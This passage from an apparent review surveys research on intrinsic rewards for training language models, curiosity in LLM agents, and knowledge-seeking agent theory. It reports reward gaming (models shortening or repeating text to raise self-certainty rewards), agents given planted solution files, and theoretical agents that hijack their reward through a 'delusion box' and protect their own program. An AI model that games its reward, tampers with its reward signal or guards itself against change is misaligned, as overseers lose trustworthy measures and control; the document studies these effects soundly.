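The share of the most common answer rises from 60% to 92%, whether that answer is right or wrong. If the correct answer is a different one with a share of 30%, its share falls to about 6%. A reward for correctness would have raised it to 76%.

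If training always penalized deviation from the original model, the share would stay at 92%. But if each round starts from the policy the last one produced, a second round raises it to 98.8% and a third to 99.8%. He et al. prove that the share approaches 100% as long as the same answer remains the most common and each update increases its share. They extend the analysis to self-certainty and the entropy rewards, and call the effect sharpening.

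Sharpening can raise accuracy without teaching the model anything new. Take 100 problems where the most common answer always has a share of 60%. On 70 of them it is correct, and on the other 30 the correct answer has a share of 30%. The model's accuracy is

0.7 · 0.6 + 0.3 · 0.3 = 51%

The model's accuracy is about 66% after one round of training and eventually reaches 70%. Asking the untrained model each question many times and taking the most common answer would have given the same 70%. Training makes the repeated attempts unnecessary, but the model still solves none of the 30 problems on which the most common answer was wrong.

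He et al. also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, with a certainty reward. The model's answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model kept its original answer and became more certain of it.

### Different rewards, different failures

In practice, accuracy falls, although the calculation predicts that it levels off. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, majority voting at first worked as well as or better than training on correct answers. Later, the model's answers became more consistent while its accuracy on test problems and the accuracy of the rewards declined. With the most stable settings they found, the collapse came after about 1,000 updates.

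They compared five rewards, and all raised accuracy before it declined, though the failures differed:

| Reward | What earns a high reward | How training fails |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | The same final answer as most other attempts | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Predictions far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Token-level entropy | Predictions with low entropy | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log probability of the tokens written | Repetitive text |
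| Probability | A high probability of the whole solution | Very short solutions |

The last failure occurs because the probability of a solution is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.99, a solution of 100 tokens has a probability of about 0.37 and one of 500 tokens about 0.007, so the model gets a higher reward by leaving out its reasoning. The average used in the entropy rewards removes this bias toward short solutions, but a model can raise an average by repeating predictable phrases.

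The proof assumes that the most common answer to each problem stays the same, so sharpening alone does not explain why a model starts to fail problems it used to get right. A likely reason is that the model uses the same parameters for every problem. A change that makes it more confident on one problem also affects its answers to others, so its most common answer to some of them can change from right to wrong.

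This influence between problems can also help. The researchers trained the model separately on each of six problems where its highest-reward solution was mostly wrong. It learned to correctly answer two other problems that it had previously got wrong. Becoming more confident in general helped with those two because the model's most confident solutions to them happened to be right.

#### What the model brings to training

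How soon a model collapses depends mostly on how well its confidence matched correctness at the start, which He and colleagues call the model prior. With majority voting on the same problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B's rewards became almost entirely wrong within 200 updates. A version with extra training on worked reasoning kept more than 80% of its rewards correct. Llama-3.1-8B, from another model family, collapsed within 40 updates.

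He and colleagues found that models with higher initial entropy collapsed sooner, which they see as evidence against the entropy explanation. They regard falling entropy as a consequence of sharpening and think it cannot predict whether a model will benefit. Zhang and colleagues instead measured how much a model gains early on. Both findings could be true, because a model with high entropy may have more formatting errors to correct in the first few updates and still collapse earlier than others.

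The time a model takes to collapse may help predict how much it would gain from ordinary training on correct answers. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse gained more from ordinary training. Running a model until it collapsed used 5.6 times fewer tokens than ordinary training. He et al. say that this test needs no correct answers, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards are accurate, and checking that requires correct answers.

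#### Small sets of problems

The researchers also varied the number of training problems while keeping the number of updates at 600. Majority voting caused a collapse with 512 or more problems, but not with 32 or 128. The small sets changed the model less. By the researchers' measure of distance from the starting model, training on 512 problems moved it about twice as far as training on 32.

Training remained safe even on 32 problems chosen because the model's most common answer was usually wrong. The model became certain of its wrong answers to those problems, but its scores on two separate competitions improved. He et al. suggest that a model can memorise 32 answers without much effect on how it reasons about other problems.

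They therefore recommend such rewards for test-time training, where a model trains briefly on the problems it has to solve. Training on 40 unlabelled competition problems improved results on those problems and on another competition. This is a sensible use if the model is usually right, but on problems where most of the model's answers are wrong, the reward can reinforce those errors.

### Programs instead of numbers

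Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where final answers are easy to compare automatically. Majority voting is difficult to apply to code because two correct programs may have almost no text in common. Jin, Zhao and colleagues therefore tested only certainty rewards in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026). Two of them had also worked on Intuitor.

Copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters were trained on 6,753 programming problems with different rewards. The comparison copy, rewarded for passing tests, scored 15.4% on LiveCodeBench after 100 updates. The copy trained with the best certainty reward scored 16.6% after 30 updates but then declined, and the one trained with self-certainty was down to 9.3% after 200.

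The model had learned to write shorter solutions. They averaged about 7,300 tokens at the start of training and between 731 and 1,049 after 100 updates with a certainty reward, compared with about 5,300 with rewards for passing tests. All four certainty rewards in the study average over tokens, which avoids a direct bias towards short text. The bias must therefore have arisen in another way, perhaps because the difficult parts of a long solution are also the uncertain ones.

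Jin and colleagues also checked whether the model's certainty still distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones after training. Certainty had risen for both, and it separated them less well than in the model trained on tests. The reward had therefore become less informative as the model learned to maximise it.

This is the same model that He and colleagues found to be stable on mathematics problems with majority voting as the reward. A good starting model is evidently not enough to prevent collapse when the reward and the kind of problem change.

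A model can also be trained on self-certainty first and on tests afterward. After 50 updates on self-certainty and 40 on tests, the model scored 15.1%, about the same as with tests alone. After 105 updates on self-certainty, the same 40 updates on tests brought it only to 12.0%. Recovery is difficult at low entropy because the model writes nearly the same solution every time, which gives the training program little to compare. In mathematics, Zhao and colleagues had found a small benefit from the same approach. One pass with self-certainty and one with correct answers gave 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% for two passes with correct answers.

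Test-time training on 279 programming problems slowed the decline but did not prevent it. When self-certainty was the reward, the share of these problems that the model solved on its first attempt fell from 16% to 10%.

### A reward that requires broader confidence

In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), Lu, Yang and colleagues tried to fix the self-certainty reward rather than replace it. In one of their runs with Intuitor, the average self-certainty of Qwen3-1.7B rose from 55.0 to 61.5 between updates 30 and 80, while its accuracy on test problems fell from 73.4% to zero.

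They suspected that the average was part of the problem. A solution with many highly predictable tokens can score well even if the model was very unsure at a few important points. Their method, SIF, therefore compares solutions at several levels of certainty:

1. For each solution, the program ranks the tokens from most to least certain and calculates the average self-certainty in ten windows along this ranking.
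2. It compares every pair of solutions to the same problem. One solution beats another if it has the higher average in at least eight of the ten windows.
3. A solution earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 otherwise.
4. The program leaves out very short solutions, and skips a problem if all its remaining solutions earn the same reward.

A solution can therefore no longer score highest through extreme certainty in a few places. Lu and colleagues tested the method on 12 sets of mathematical and scientific problems. The table shows average accuracy, measured for SIF at the end of training and for the other methods at the point where accuracy on a separate set of problems was highest.

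| Model | Before training | Self-certainty | Majority voting | SIF | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 35.6% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 43.7% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

SIF did better than plain self-certainty on all three models, but majority voting still beat it on Llama. SIF also did better than training on correct answers, which is surprising and may reflect the settings of that comparison as much as the quality of the reward.

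SIF made the decline much smaller but did not remove it. Between the middle and the end of one run, accuracy on the training problems fell by 4 percentage points with SIF and by 44 with Intuitor. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the models were small and the training set was limited, so it is not yet known whether SIF prevents collapse or only delays it. The reward still comes from the model's own predictions, so a wrong solution can earn it if it is written confidently throughout.

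### Models that also write the problems

All these methods still need somebody to supply problems. *LongZero* (2026) describes a second group of systems in which the model also proposes the tasks and learns from solving them.

A system that writes its own problems needs a reason to write useful ones. If the model always solves a problem, it learns nothing from it, and if it never does, it has no success to learn from. R-Zero, a system from 2025 that He and colleagues describe, uses one model to write problems and another to solve them. The problem-writer earns the most when the solver's confidence is near 50%, and loses reward for repeating itself. A simple formula with this property is

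r = 1 − 2 · |c − ½|

where c is the share of the solver's attempts that reach its most common answer. If 9 of 10 attempts agree, the problem earns 0.2, and if 5 agree, it earns 1. As the solver improves, problems that used to earn 1 earn less, so the problem-writer has to find harder ones.

Middling confidence doesn't guarantee that the solver can learn from a problem. If the problem-writer asks whether a coin landed on heads without describing the throw, the solver's answers may stay evenly split however long it trains. A reward for learning progress would avoid favouring such questions. CPMobius, a 2026 system, comes close to this by rewarding the problem-writer for changes in the solver's performance.

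R-Zero's solver learns by majority voting, with no outside check on whether its answers are right. The problem-writer also tends to write problems on which the solver's attempts disagree, where the most common answer is least trustworthy. By He and colleagues' analysis, training should make the solver more confident in its answers to these problems too, whether or not those answers are correct.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) keeps an external check on the model's answers by running code. One model both sets and solves programming tasks, and it learns to set tasks that challenge it at its current ability. In each task, the model must predict a program's output from its input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits given examples. Suppose the model writes a program that reverses a list and adds 1 to every number, and chooses the input 4, 7. A computer runs the program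 and gets 8, 5. If the model then predicts 5, 8, it earns no reward for the answer, even if it is completely confident.

The model chooses its own problems, but running the code determines which solutions are right. He and colleagues expect rewards of this kind to remain useful for longer, because a computer runs programs just as reliably when the model becomes more capable. They tested a weaker form of checking on number puzzles, where the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target and then judge whether its own solution was correct. Judging a solution to these puzzles is much easier than finding one. The judgements became less accurate at first, as the model found ways to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered, and the model solved more puzzles than with an entropy reward.

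He and colleagues class these judgements as external because they rely on a calculation that is easy to check. But the model still gives the verdict, and a less capable version did well with only one of two prompts asking for that verdict. Running code is a more reliable test, though it works only for tasks that can be written as a program.

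## Language-model agents that must choose what to investigate

Some models in the previous section wrote their own problems, but the kind of problem was already set. Many requests to language models are less specific. A scientist may ask an agent to look into a dataset, or a company may give it files and tools and ask it to make itself useful, and the agent has to decide what is worth finding out. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, most models did this poorly. They tended to repeat themselves when they had no task, and often ignored useful information they found while working on one.

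### A folder of files and no task

Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, gave a small language model, Qwen3-4B, tools for listing, reading and writing files. It worked in the folder that held its own program. Each run had four steps:

1. The agent reads the user's message, if there is one.
2. It writes a task for itself. If the user has set a task, the agent may change or replace it.
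3. It works on the task by writing code, running it and reading the output.
4. It saves a summary to a file that it can read in later runs.

The agent's instructions were to be curious and explore its surroundings, but it received no reward for doing so, and its parameters never changed.

The agent followed precise instructions well. When a user asked what the next user query would be, it found the main program, read the list of queries there and gave the right answer. When it had to choose its own tasks, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a temperature converter, and programs that check for leap years, prime numbers and palindromes. It also wrote several programs that recognise square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that such exercises are common in the model's training data.

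Some of the repetition came from poor record-keeping. The agent sometimes saved a result without the task that had produced it, and then set itself the same task in the next run. It looked through the folder only if its instructions encouraged this, and then often read the same files in a loop. Users could steer it towards more novel tasks, but it didn't save their advice, so the effect soon wore off. The researchers report no counts and tested only one small model, so their observations don't establish how common these problems are.

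### Six potions to choose from

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, measured goal choice more precisely by comparing 175 people with five language models in a potion-brewing game. Each of six potions had a fixed recipe of two or four ingredients in a particular order. A player chose a potion, tried a sequence of ingredients and saw whether the flask filled. A random guess had a 1 in 12 chance of success for the easier potions and 1 in 24 for the harder ones.

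After a short practice phase, players made 144 attempts at potions of their choice. They then took a surprise test on every recipe. People received no extra payment for learning the recipes. The models played a text version 50 times each, with a record of all their earlier attempts in the prompt. One of them, Centaur, had been trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate people.

| Average | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
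|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct during free choice | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
| Correct in the surprise test | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |
| Chose an easier potion | 61% | 62% | 93% | 62% | 88% | 63% |
| Chose the same potion again | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |

In a typical run, GPT-5 found one easy recipe and brewed that potion for the rest of the game. Its median score in the test was 17%, the score expected of a player who knows one recipe out of six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred the first potion on the list in all 50 runs and usually kept trying it without success. Gemini 2.5 Pro explored much as people did and learned nearly all the recipes, but its runs varied less than people's did.

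GPT-5 used minimal reasoning in this comparison. When Molinaro and colleagues asked it to think step by step, it got 99% right during free choice but only 32% in the test, so it was still mostly repeating what worked. Telling models to act like the human participants made little difference. A newer model, GPT-5.4, played the original version in a web browser with more reasoning. It chose the same potion again 84% of the time and got 18% right in the test.

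The researchers describe repeating a known recipe as reward hacking. That seems harsh, because nobody had told the models to learn all six recipes, and brewing one potion reliably is a reasonable reading of a game about brewing potions. The result still matters to anyone who gives a model a vague request and expects it to explore as a person would. Gemini's scores show that language models are not inherently limited in this way.

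Models can also have stable preferences between tasks that someone else wrote. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models to rate their motivation for various tasks from 0 to 100. Coding tasks scored high and counting to a billion scored low. In separate sessions, the models chose between pairs of tasks, and the ones they consistently chose had ratings about 12 points higher on average. This makes their choices predictable, but it doesn't show that they would think of worthwhile tasks themselves.

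### Agents that find the answer and ignore it

An agent with a clear task also needs some curiosity, because it may come across something useful that it wasn't looking for. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this by leaving the complete solution where agents would see it. In the benchmarks Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software), they put a file called "solution.sh" in the working folder. In AppWorld, where agents manage email, notes and calendars, they added a command whose help text stated that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

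The researchers recorded whether the solution appeared in the output of an agent's command, and whether the agent then opened it, ran it or otherwise referred to it in a command. The table gives the range for three models.

| Benchmark | Attempts that found the solution | Attempts that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | at most 6.3% |

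The help text appeared in 97.5% of gpt-oss-120b's AppWorld attempts, but the model called the command in 0.5%. Its success rate there rose only from 40.5% to 43.1% when the solution was available.

The agents probably didn't refuse to use the solutions deliberately, whether because they suspected a trap or because they considered it cheating to look. Engländer and colleagues had another language model read the agents' reasoning after they found a solution and didn't use it. The reasoning typically didn't mention the solution at all, though a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what influences it. Agents used the solution much more often when the researchers put it in the user's request or in the agent's first reasoning step, so they were able to understand it.

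Several changes made agents more likely to use what they found:

- More reasoning helped. Among Terminal-Bench attempts that found the solution, gpt-oss-120b used it in 18% with low reasoning effort and 46% with high effort.
- Fewer tools helped. A dedicated file editor raised success rates on SWE-Bench but made agents less likely to use a solution they had found. The researchers suspect that agents with an editor start editing before they have looked around.
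- Instructions to investigate every discovered file helped most among the prompts tested. The same prompt also gave the best results on the ordinary version of Terminal-Bench.

Even with all of these changes, agents ignored the solution in most attempts. A model trained only on AppWorld tasks used the available solution less often than one trained on a broader set. It solved more AppWorld tasks at the first attempt (44.2% against 34.5%) but slightly fewer when given ten attempts (65.8% against 69.0%). The researchers also tried three kinds of training meant to make agents respond to surprises, such as removing a file halfway through a task and later putting it back, but none of them helped.

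Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents learn to ignore surprises because their training examples contain so few. In those examples, an expert runs a command to get a particular piece of information, gets it and carries on. An agent can imitate this perfectly without checking whether the output contains anything else of interest.

### Five conditions for curiosity

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), including Jürgen Schmidhuber, argue that current language-model agents explore by chance rather than out of curiosity. They point out that a model's parameters are normally fixed while people use it, so the same text always leads to the same probabilities for the next token. A program can sample more randomly, generate many answers and keep the best, or search through a tree of partial solutions. These methods change which answer comes out, but they don't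 change the model's predictions about its environment.

The group therefore wants to reserve the word "curiosity" for agents that meet the first four conditions in the table. An agent that also meets the fifth is curious in an open-ended way. They propose tests for the first four that don't require access to the model's internals.

| Condition | What it requires | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | The agent predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions. | Score its predictions against what happens. |
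| Update from interaction | Its predictions improve during the episode because of what it observes. | Check that its errors on new cases fall by more than those of an agent without these observations. |
| Act to learn | It prefers actions that should improve its predictions. | Offer actions of similar value for the task. It should pick the more informative one, and lose this preference when its intrinsic signal is off. |
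| Retain the improvement | What it has learned remains available after the original observations have left its context. | Clear the context. Its accuracy should survive, but not if its stored memory is erased too. |
| Choose what to investigate | It decides for itself what to predict. | None |

Suppose a website has stopped showing new prices, and an agent thinks the cause is equally likely to be the database or a cache of old pages. Reloading the page would show the old prices in either case, so the agent would learn nothing. Clearing the cache would bring up new prices only if the cache was the cause, so the result would give the agent 1 bit of information. A curious agent clears the cache first, updates its explanation and remembers the result for the next fault. An agent that only generates varied ideas might try either action first.

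Storing experience isn't enough to meet these conditions. Amayuelas and colleagues discuss Reflexion, which saves comments on its past failures, and Voyager, which builds a library of useful programs. Both can act differently because of what they have stored, but neither predicts what its surroundings will do and scores the prediction. The same seems true of the agent with the folder, although it chose its own tasks. Systems such as The AI Scientist and AlphaEvolve carry out long research projects, but on problems that people define.

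The test for acting to learn works if an agent has a separate curiosity reward that researchers can turn off, but a model that has come to prefer informative actions through ordinary training may have no such reward. For systems whose internal workings are hard to inspect, Amayuelas and colleagues say we should conclude that curiosity "has not been demonstrated", rather than that it is absent. This is more cautious than their main claim that current agents do not explore curiously.

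### Three objections

The most serious objection is that language models can learn in context, so an agent's predictions become more accurate as it collects observations. Other researchers have described this as implicit Bayesian inference, in which the examples in the prompt make some explanations more probable than others. Gemini learned nearly all the potion recipes this way. If learning means that experience improves later predictions, it shouldn't matter whether the improvement is in the parameters or in the text the model reads.

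Amayuelas and colleagues accept that such learning can meet the first two conditions, but argue that the agent still doesn't choose its actions for what they would teach it, and that the improvement disappears when the observations no longer fit in the context. The second objection is weaker for an agent that saves notes and reads them later. For such an agent, the disagreement is mainly about whether it acts in order to learn, which is a question for experiments. Elmoznino and colleagues trained a policy to act in order to learn, using a fixed sequence model, but their rewards were reliable only when actions didn't change the situation that followed.

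Another objection is that agents with tools do investigate. A coding agent runs a program, reads the error message and revises its explanation of the fault, and it couldn't have obtained that message by sampling more text. Amayuelas and colleagues reply that interaction is necessary but not sufficient, and cite the experiments with hidden solutions. Those experiments only partly support the reply. They show that agents often neglect information they didn't expect, but an agent that does so can still learn from the output it asked for.

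Finally, reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters so that, over many episodes, its behaviour fits its environment better. Amayuelas and colleagues consider this too late, because a curious agent has to revise its predictions in time to choose its next action. They acknowledge that methods for continual learning are shortening this delay. The game-playing agents in earlier sections also learned over millions of steps, but they learned from experience that their curiosity reward led them to seek. A language model trained in the same way could reasonably count as curious during training, but no longer once its developers fixed its parameters and released it.

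### A bonus for unlikely text

Some researchers add a curiosity reward when they train language models, but they usually base it on the model's own text. One reason may be that there is little else to predict. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that in ordinary training the next state is the text so far plus the token the model has just written. A world model could predict this perfectly from the start, so its prediction error would always be zero.

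*CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead gives a bonus based on perplexity, according to Amayuelas and colleagues. Perplexity measures how unlikely a response was under the model that wrote it:

perplexity = exp(average surprisal per token, in nats)

The perplexity is 2 if the model gave each token a probability of ½, and 1,000 if it gave each a probability of 0.001. The bonus therefore has the opposite effect to the confidence rewards in the previous section, and it can counteract their tendency to make a model's answers all alike.

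The formula also risks rewarding nonsense, because a string of random words is very unlikely and so has a higher perplexity than any sensible new idea. A reward for correct answers limits this risk. If a correct answer earns 1 and the bonus is at most 0.2, nonsense can never earn more than a correct answer. But when none of the model's attempts solve a problem, the bonus is the only reward, and the least coherent attempt may earn the most. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not an experimental finding about *CDE*.

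Amayuelas and colleagues accept that varied output can be useful, for example by helping a model escape a poor strategy. They don't count the bonus as curiosity because it doesn't meet their first condition. A model can write a highly unusual solution without learning anything about how its environment responds.

### Hypotheses that guide an explorer

Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLLM*, built a system that Amayuelas and colleagues accept as meeting the first four conditions. It explores a text game in which water makes a seed grow, a grown plant feeds a small baby animal, and two grown plants feed a large one. The game has no score. The system repeats these steps 400 times:

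1. A small neural network, the explorer, acts in the game and collects events.
2. A language model calculates how probable each event was, given a list of hypotheses in its prompt, such as a rule about what water does to seeds.
3. The language model proposes new hypotheses, and the program tests them on the latest 150 events. It always accepts a list that makes these events more probable, and occasionally accepts a worse one, to avoid getting stuck.
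4. The explorer learns to maximise an intrinsic reward calculated from the language model's predictions.

Levy and colleagues compared three such rewards: prediction error, measured as surprisal; the absolute value of learning progress on each event; and learning progress averaged over categories of event that the researchers had defined. The table shows how much the hypotheses improved predictions over the whole run. A score of 0 means no improvement, 1 means perfect prediction throughout, and a negative score means the hypotheses made predictions worse.

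| How the explorer chose actions | Growing a plant | Growing a small animal | Growing a large animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Learning progress on each event | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Learning progress by category | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Prediction error worked best, even though it is vulnerable to the noisy TV problem. In this game, more complex events had longer descriptions, which are harder for a language model to predict, so the largest errors led the explorer to the events that mattered most. Levy and colleagues don't expect this match between error and importance in more complex environments. Learning progress measured on single events was too noisy to guide the explorer, which mostly moved around. Measuring progress over categories of events was more stable, but it depended on people supplying the categories.

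The system's predictions improved less than one might expect from these scores. After exploration driven by prediction error, the correct result of growing a plant was among the model's three most likely predictions 74% of the time, up from 0% beforehand. For growing the small animal, the figure was only 2%. When the researchers changed the wording of the game, the model again failed on all three kinds of growth, partly because its hypotheses contained examples copied from the old wording. Training the language model directly on the same events gave perfect results in the original game and 67% for the large animal in the reworded one.

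### Systems that choose within a human frame

Before exploration begins, *SENSEI* (2025) uses a vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text, to compare how interesting the images in a dataset are. It turns these comparisons into an intrinsic reward that leads the agent to interesting situations. A second intrinsic reward then leads the agent from there to places where a lack of experience makes its world model uncertain. In both test environments, the agent collected more task reward than Plan2Explore, an earlier exploration method, and it solved tasks with sparse rewards while it was still exploring.

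Amayuelas and colleagues point out that SENSEI's measure of what is interesting stays fixed during exploration. It also depends on the judgements of the model that compares the pictures. Molinaro and colleagues warn that researchers have often assumed, without testing, that such judgements match people's, and results from their potion game give some reason to doubt that they do.

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to research data. The system receives a dataset but no research question. A language model proposes a hypothesis and estimates how likely it is to be true, the system runs an analysis, and the model estimates again. The reward is Bayesian surprise, which measures how much the estimate changed. By the formula for information gain given earlier, a change from 20% to 90% yields about 1.65 bits, and one from 90% to 95% only about 0.02. A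 tree search uses these rewards to decide which line of research to continue.

Across 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, the system produced 5–29% more discoveries that surprised the language model than competing methods did. Since the system was rewarded for surprising the model, this mainly shows that the search works. Agarwal and colleagues asked experts, who found two thirds of the discoveries surprising. The experts' judgments are better evidence, but a surprising result can still be unimportant or come from a mistake in the analysis. People supplied the datasets, which limit what the system can investigate.

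*MAGELLAN* (2025) applies learning progress to agents with a very large number of goals described in words. An agent can't practise every goal often enough to measure its progress on each, so MAGELLAN uses the agent's own language model to estimate progress from the meaning of the goals. If an agent is getting better at growing carrots, for example, MAGELLAN may predict that it will also improve at growing tomatoes, before it has tried. Earlier methods struggled with so many goals or, like one of the rewards in WorldLLM, needed experts to sort them into categories. With these estimates, the agent mastered every goal in a large set. It chose which goals to practise, but the researchers supplied the set.

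## Would an AI that wants only knowledge be safe?

The systems in the previous section explored datasets, games and goals that people had chosen. Some researchers have asked what a far more capable machine would do without such limits if knowledge were its only aim. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau argued that, unlike a machine that seeks reward, it would not fool itself. In 2023, Elon Musk argued that it would also preserve humanity, because people are interesting. Ring and Orseau's argument is a good one for an idealised agent, but it addresses what the agent observes, not how it treats people. Musk's argument has a larger gap, because an AI could find people interesting and still experiment on them.

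### Ruling out possible worlds

The theory starts from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learning agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI treats its environment as an unknown computer program that takes actions as input and produces observations and rewards. Before it has observed anything, it gives each program a weight of 2^−n, where n is the program's length in bits, so a 10-bit program gets 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. It then discards every program that would have produced different observations, and takes the action with the highest expected reward under the remaining programs. No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider every possible program.

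AIXI depends on somebody to define its rewards, and Orseau (2014) notes in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents* that it can settle on behaviour that is not the best available. If AIXI wrongly believes that a door probably leads to a room with no reward and no exit, it may never open the door and discover the mistake.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, describe an agent that plans like AIXI but has a different utility, the quantity it tries to maximise:

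u(h) = −ρ(h)

Here h is the history of actions and observations, and ρ(h) is the total weight of the programs that are still consistent with it. The agent gains by making its history as improbable as possible, because an improbable history rules out many programs. Only what the agent will know a fixed number of steps ahead counts.

Suppose four programs remain, each with a weight of ¼. The table shows what the agent can expect from four actions. The last column gives the result if the utility is surprisal, −log₂ ρ(h), which later versions of the agent use.

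| Action | What the four programs predict | Average of −ρ(h) | Average surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the wall | The same result | −1 | 0 bits |
| Turn the key | One result from three, another from the fourth | −0.63 | 0.81 bits |
| Lift the lid | One result from two, another from the other two | −0.50 | 1 bit |
| Read the dial | Four different results | −0.25 | 2 bits |

With either utility, the agent reads the dial, which will tell it exactly which program it is in.

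This works if the environment is deterministic. If the environment contains a coin, every toss halves the probability of the history and gives the agent another bit of surprisal, which is the noisy TV problem again. Orseau said in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that the 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever. Orseau et al. (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, therefore replaced surprisal with information gain, calculated by the formula given earlier from the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in. Tossing a coin that the agent already knows is fair then gives it no reward. In a deterministic environment, information gain equals surprisal on average.

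The main results concern how well these agents explore. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proved that, for certain ways of weighting the future, its agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning that it eventually acts as well, by its own measure, as an agent that knew the environment from the start. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), this holds for both versions in all deterministic environments that a computer could simulate. AIXI has no such guarantee, because it has to weigh exploration against the rewards it already knows how to get, while a knowledge-seeking agent only has to explore.

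The 2013 agent also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, and it avoids traps it could not escape. An agent rewarded for correct predictions might enter a trap where every action has the same result, and predict perfectly from then on. The knowledge-seeking agent gives such a trap no value, because it would learn nothing more there.

### The delusion box

An agent with enough control over its surroundings may find it easier to tamper with its reward than to earn it. Ring and Orseau model this with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the agent and the rest of its environment. Every observation passes through the box. At each step, the agent sends the box a program that can leave the observation unchanged or replace it with anything the agent chooses.

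For an agent that maximises reward, the reward is part of the observation, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it gives to having such a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has one but doesn't use it. The two options are then worth:

- with the box, more than P
- without the box, less than P · r̄ + (1 − P)

The agent therefore uses the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). It needs to be about 67% sure that the box exists if it expects an average reward of 0.5 without it, and about 91% sure if it expects 0.9. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, a later paper that Hutter co-wrote, accepts that AIXI eventually hijacks its reward.

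Two other agents also use the box. One has a goal defined by what it observes, such as seeing a finished building, and can have the box show it the building. The other tries to predict its observations, and can have the box show it the same thing forever. Both then stop observing the real world. The reward-maximising agent needs to replace only the reward, so it can still see everything else. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user who can still reason.

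A knowledge-seeking agent has less to gain from the box. Because it wrote the box's program, it already knows what the program will show, so seeing the result rules out nothing. Orseau told Muehlhauser that knowledge "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". If there are 64 equally likely environments and 16 of them contain a delusion box, an agent with its sensors covered can learn at most that it is in one of those 16, which lowers ρ(h) to 0.25. To find out which one, it has to look at the world behind the box, which can lower ρ(h) to 1/64.

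### What the argument assumes

Ring and Orseau argue for this but do not prove it. They assume an agent that chooses its actions with full knowledge of how the environment will respond, and they expect an agent that is still learning to behave similarly. They claim only that the agent "will not consistently use" the box, so it may use it now and then.

The agent must also have unlimited computing power. A real agent could tell the box to display the result of a calculation too long for it to do itself, such as the output of a complicated random number generator. It would be unable to predict the output even though it had written the program, so an agent rewarded for surprisal could keep earning reward from the box indefinitely.

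The agent must also be unable to change its reward directly. The delusion box changes the agent's observations, but the agent calculates its utility elsewhere. In the game-playing agents described earlier, curiosity was a number that a program computed and the policy learned to increase. If such an agent could write to the memory that holds this number, it could set this measure of its knowledge as high as it liked without learning anything.

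Agents with aims other than knowledge can also resist the box. Orseau thought that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial aim with this property. Bill Hibbard replied in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent can define its utility over its model of the world instead of over its observations. An agent that values somebody's health would then reject the box, because its model predicts that false observations would not improve that person's health. This requires an accurate model, but an agent with a bad model has more basic problems, like Hibbard's example of a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it.

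Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's program, which gives the agent something like a life to lose. Once the box supplies maximum reward, the reward-maximising agent only has to survive, which means protecting the program that operates the box. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its program, but it has to keep investigating because survival alone brings it no knowledge. Ring and Orseau therefore conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best suited to an artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. They judge an agent by whether it does what its designers intended, and don't consider what would happen to anyone living in the environment it investigates.

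### Musk's argument from interest

Musk considered that question when he launched his AI company, xAI, in July 2023. McBride and Metz (2023), in *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*, report that he wanted a general intelligence whose overarching purpose was to understand the universe. He expected a maximally curious AI to be "pro-humanity", Fortune (2023) reported, since "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity". The argument needs at least five premises, of which Musk stated roughly the first three:

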